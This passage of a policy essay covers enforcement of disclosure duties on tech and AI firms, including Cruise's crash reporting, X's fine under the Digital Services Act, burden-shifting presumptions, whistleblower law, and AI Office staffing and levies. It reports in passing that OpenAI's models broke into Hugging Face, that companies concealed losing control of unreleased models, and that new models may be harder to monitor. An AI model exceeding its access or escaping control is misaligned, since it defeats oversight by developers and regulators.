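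Cruise's written crash reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection apparently kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video.

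Cruise paid three penalties for its incomplete account:

- $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA;
- $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation.

The penalties totalled about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so a fine of that size could hardly have influenced anyone's decisions. Losing its permits did hurt Cruise. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless operations in California, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the US, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, though it blamed cost and competition.

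A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that staff had set out to deceive them. If that is right, the deterrence formula describes the case badly, because nobody at Cruise weighed the gain from silence against the risk. Staff hoped the video would make an explanation unnecessary. Heavier fines do little to prevent this kind of silence, but a form with a question about what the vehicle did after the impact might have helped.

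### What X paid for shutting out researchers

The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was its first under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Of this, €45 million was for selling the blue tick as a sign of verification without properly checking who was behind an account, €35 million was for an inadequate advertising archive, and €40 million was for obstructing researchers.

The last two sums were for withholding information. X's archive left out the content and topic of advertisements and the legal entity that paid for them, which made scams and covert campaigns hard to trace. X also barred researchers from collecting public data themselves, and put those who applied for access through a process that the Commission considered needlessly obstructive.

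The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and approved X's plan to comply in July 2026, more than two and a half years later. In the meantime, researchers could not properly study events such as the 2024 European elections in time for their findings to matter, and later access can't recover posts that users have since deleted. If X wanted to avoid scrutiny in that period, it largely succeeded, for a fine of €40 million that it is still contesting. The DSA allows periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover if a company continues to defy a decision, but they can start only after the Commission has made that decision.

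### Presuming the fact a company won't document

Courts can penalize a company for missing records without fining it, by presuming that the records would have counted against it. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements that its staff could not understand, and women earned less on average. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. She does not have to show how it works.

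*Meister* (2012) went a little further. A job applicant suspected discrimination and asked who had been hired. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one factor in presuming discrimination.

The same reasoning would apply to the hypothetical lender. Suppose a refused applicant shows that the loan model approves her ethnic group far less often than others, and the lender cannot produce the log that would explain why. If the court presumes discrimination, the missing records hurt the lender's case, so the lender has a reason to keep them from the start, even if the supervisor would never have noticed they were missing. But the applicant still has to find the first piece of evidence, and a single applicant can't see approval rates by group.

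Newer EU law applies the idea to software, including AI. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence the court ordered it to produce. The company can still rebut the presumption. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would help a patient harmed by a medical AI system but not someone refused a loan. In 2022 the Commission proposed a similar presumption for a wider range of AI cases, but it later withdrew the proposal.

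Regulators can also limit a provider's access to the market. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a national authority can order a provider that has no technical documentation to supply it, and can restrict the system or withdraw it from the market if the provider doesn't. The authority need not prove that the model is unfair, so the lender's supplier could lose customers just for lacking the documentation.

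Presumptions are dangerous when an authority uses them to punish, because they would treat a small supplier that carelessly lost a file like a company that destroyed one. EU courts also limit how far an authority can make a company help prove its own guilt. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but could not compel answers that amounted to admitting a breach. It would therefore be safer to use presumptions for compensation and corrective orders, and to require ordinary proof for fines.

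### What whistleblowers can reveal

A presumption helps only when somebody knows which record should exist. An employee may know that nobody made it. Suppose the software company's managers decided in a phone call not to test approval rates by group because they expected a bad result. The file would contain truthful reports on error rates but no trace of the call. An engineer who was on the call could tell the regulator which test was missing, who decided against it and why.

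Employees can also reveal records that an authority didn't know to request. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave US authorities and journalists thousands of pages of internal research, including studies of Instagram's effect on teenagers. A regulator with the right powers could have demanded this research, but only if it had known the research existed.

Whistleblowers can be wrong, see only part of a decision, or hold a grudge, so an authority has to check what they say, usually against the records that their information helps it find. A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and signed by many others, cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" and says that companies were not fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. It gives no details that a reader could check.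 Although it cites whistleblowers, the letter leaves protection for them out of its minimum demands and lists it among other measures that deserve attention.

Employees who expose wrongdoing take a considerable risk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different responsibilities.

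Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. In health care, where US law often gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers such rewards. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. At those rates, a maximum fine on the company with a turnover of €10 billion would earn an employee at least €30 million. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 would earn at most $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher's shares gain in a good month.

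### The AI Office's tool and California's protections

The AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a provider can use it to send the Office documents in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions anonymously. It is one of three channels that 高 describes. The other two take complaints from the public and from companies that build on general-purpose models.

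The tool is only a channel for reports. Protection from retaliation comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

SB 53 protects fewer people. Its special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably most engineers. Those employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and a frontier developer may not punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. This is an improvement, because until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise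 it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, but it mainly covers breaches of law, and much risky behaviour at an AI company is legal.

These laws leave a gap for employees in California who report to European regulators. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention foreign regulators. A safety researcher in San Francisco could send evidence to the AI Office through its tool, but if the company fired them for it, neither California's special protections nor a European court might be of much help. Many of the people with the most to report to the AI Office are in this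 position. Their best protection is anonymity, which fails when so few people knew a fact that the company can work out who reported it.

Investigations can also expose a source. A company accused of a breach has a right to see the evidence against it, and the Commission's file may show who supplied it. The Commission has drafted procedures for cases in which the AI Office supervises AI systems as well as models. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's safeguards on access to the file but recommends stronger protection for third parties who supply information.

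### Who would do the work

A regulator needs staff who can tell when a company's answer is incomplete. In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also worked on research funding, industrial policy and international relations. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Even if OpenAI told the Commission privately first, the Commission still relied on OpenAI to find out.

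The AI Office wouldn't need an enormous staff. If it spent 28 person-weeks a year on each of 30 providers, as METR did on Anthropic in the autumn, it would need 840 person-weeks, or about 19 people working 44 weeks each. METR's assessment, however, concentrated on the pace of research at Anthropic and left most other risks aside. Recruiting the 19 people would be harder than funding their posts. Frontier developers offer experienced researchers several times an EU official's salary, and the people best able to judge a company's evidence have often worked at that company or hope to.

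In 2025 the Office tried to buy some of the expertise it needs by inviting bids for about €9 million of technical help, including tests for dangerous biological and hacking capabilities. Contractors can run such tests, but someone in the Office still has to decide which to commission and whether to believe the results. Otherwise the Office will depend on evaluators instead of the companies, and those evaluators may rely on the same companies for access.

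Relying on companies for knowledge also affects which questions an authority thinks to ask. The Commission has had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, and the companies hold most of the evidence on this. To verify companies' claims itself, as the open letter's signatories want, the EU would need its own computers and its own engineers who have trained large models. Some of these engineers might come on short secondments from universities, so that they would not go straight back to a company they had inspected.

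### Making companies pay for supervision

With a levy, regulators could fund this work without competing for public money every year. Under the DSA, the largest platforms pay the Commission a supervisory fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no such fee. Copying the DSA's formula would be a mistake because it is based on profit, and several frontier developers have made large losses. A fee of 0.05 per cent of turnover would raise €5 million a year from the company with a turnover of €10 billion, enough for 33 staff at €150,000 each. If those staff raised the chance of detecting a concealed breach from 10 to 15 per cent, the expected fine, assuming the maximum is imposed, would rise by €15 million.

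New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator and lets it charge large developers for its running costs.

Levies can also make a regulator afraid of losing the companies that pay them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual provided between 12 and 15 per cent of the office's revenue. A Senate investigation found that the office had identified serious problems at the bank for years but failed to act on them before it collapsed in 2008. Congress later abolished the office. There are so few frontier AI developers that one might provide an even larger share of a levy, so the law should fix the rate and not let companies choose their supervisor.

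In New York City, most test complaints under the hiring law never reached the responsible department, a problem that money alone would not have fixed. The EU may have a similar problem on a larger scale, since most member states were late in naming even a contact point. 高 concludes that enforcement against high-risk systems will depend heavily on what national authorities can do.

The delay matters less for the lender, because its financial supervisor already exists, has experience examining loan files and has powers under other laws. A person rejected by hiring software may live in a country where no authority has ever examined such a tool. The postponement to December 2027 gives these countries a year to hire and train people, but a government can hardly start recruiting before it decides which authority is responsible. The Act allows the Commission to designate testing centres that advise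 national authorities, so small countries would not each have to build their own laboratory.
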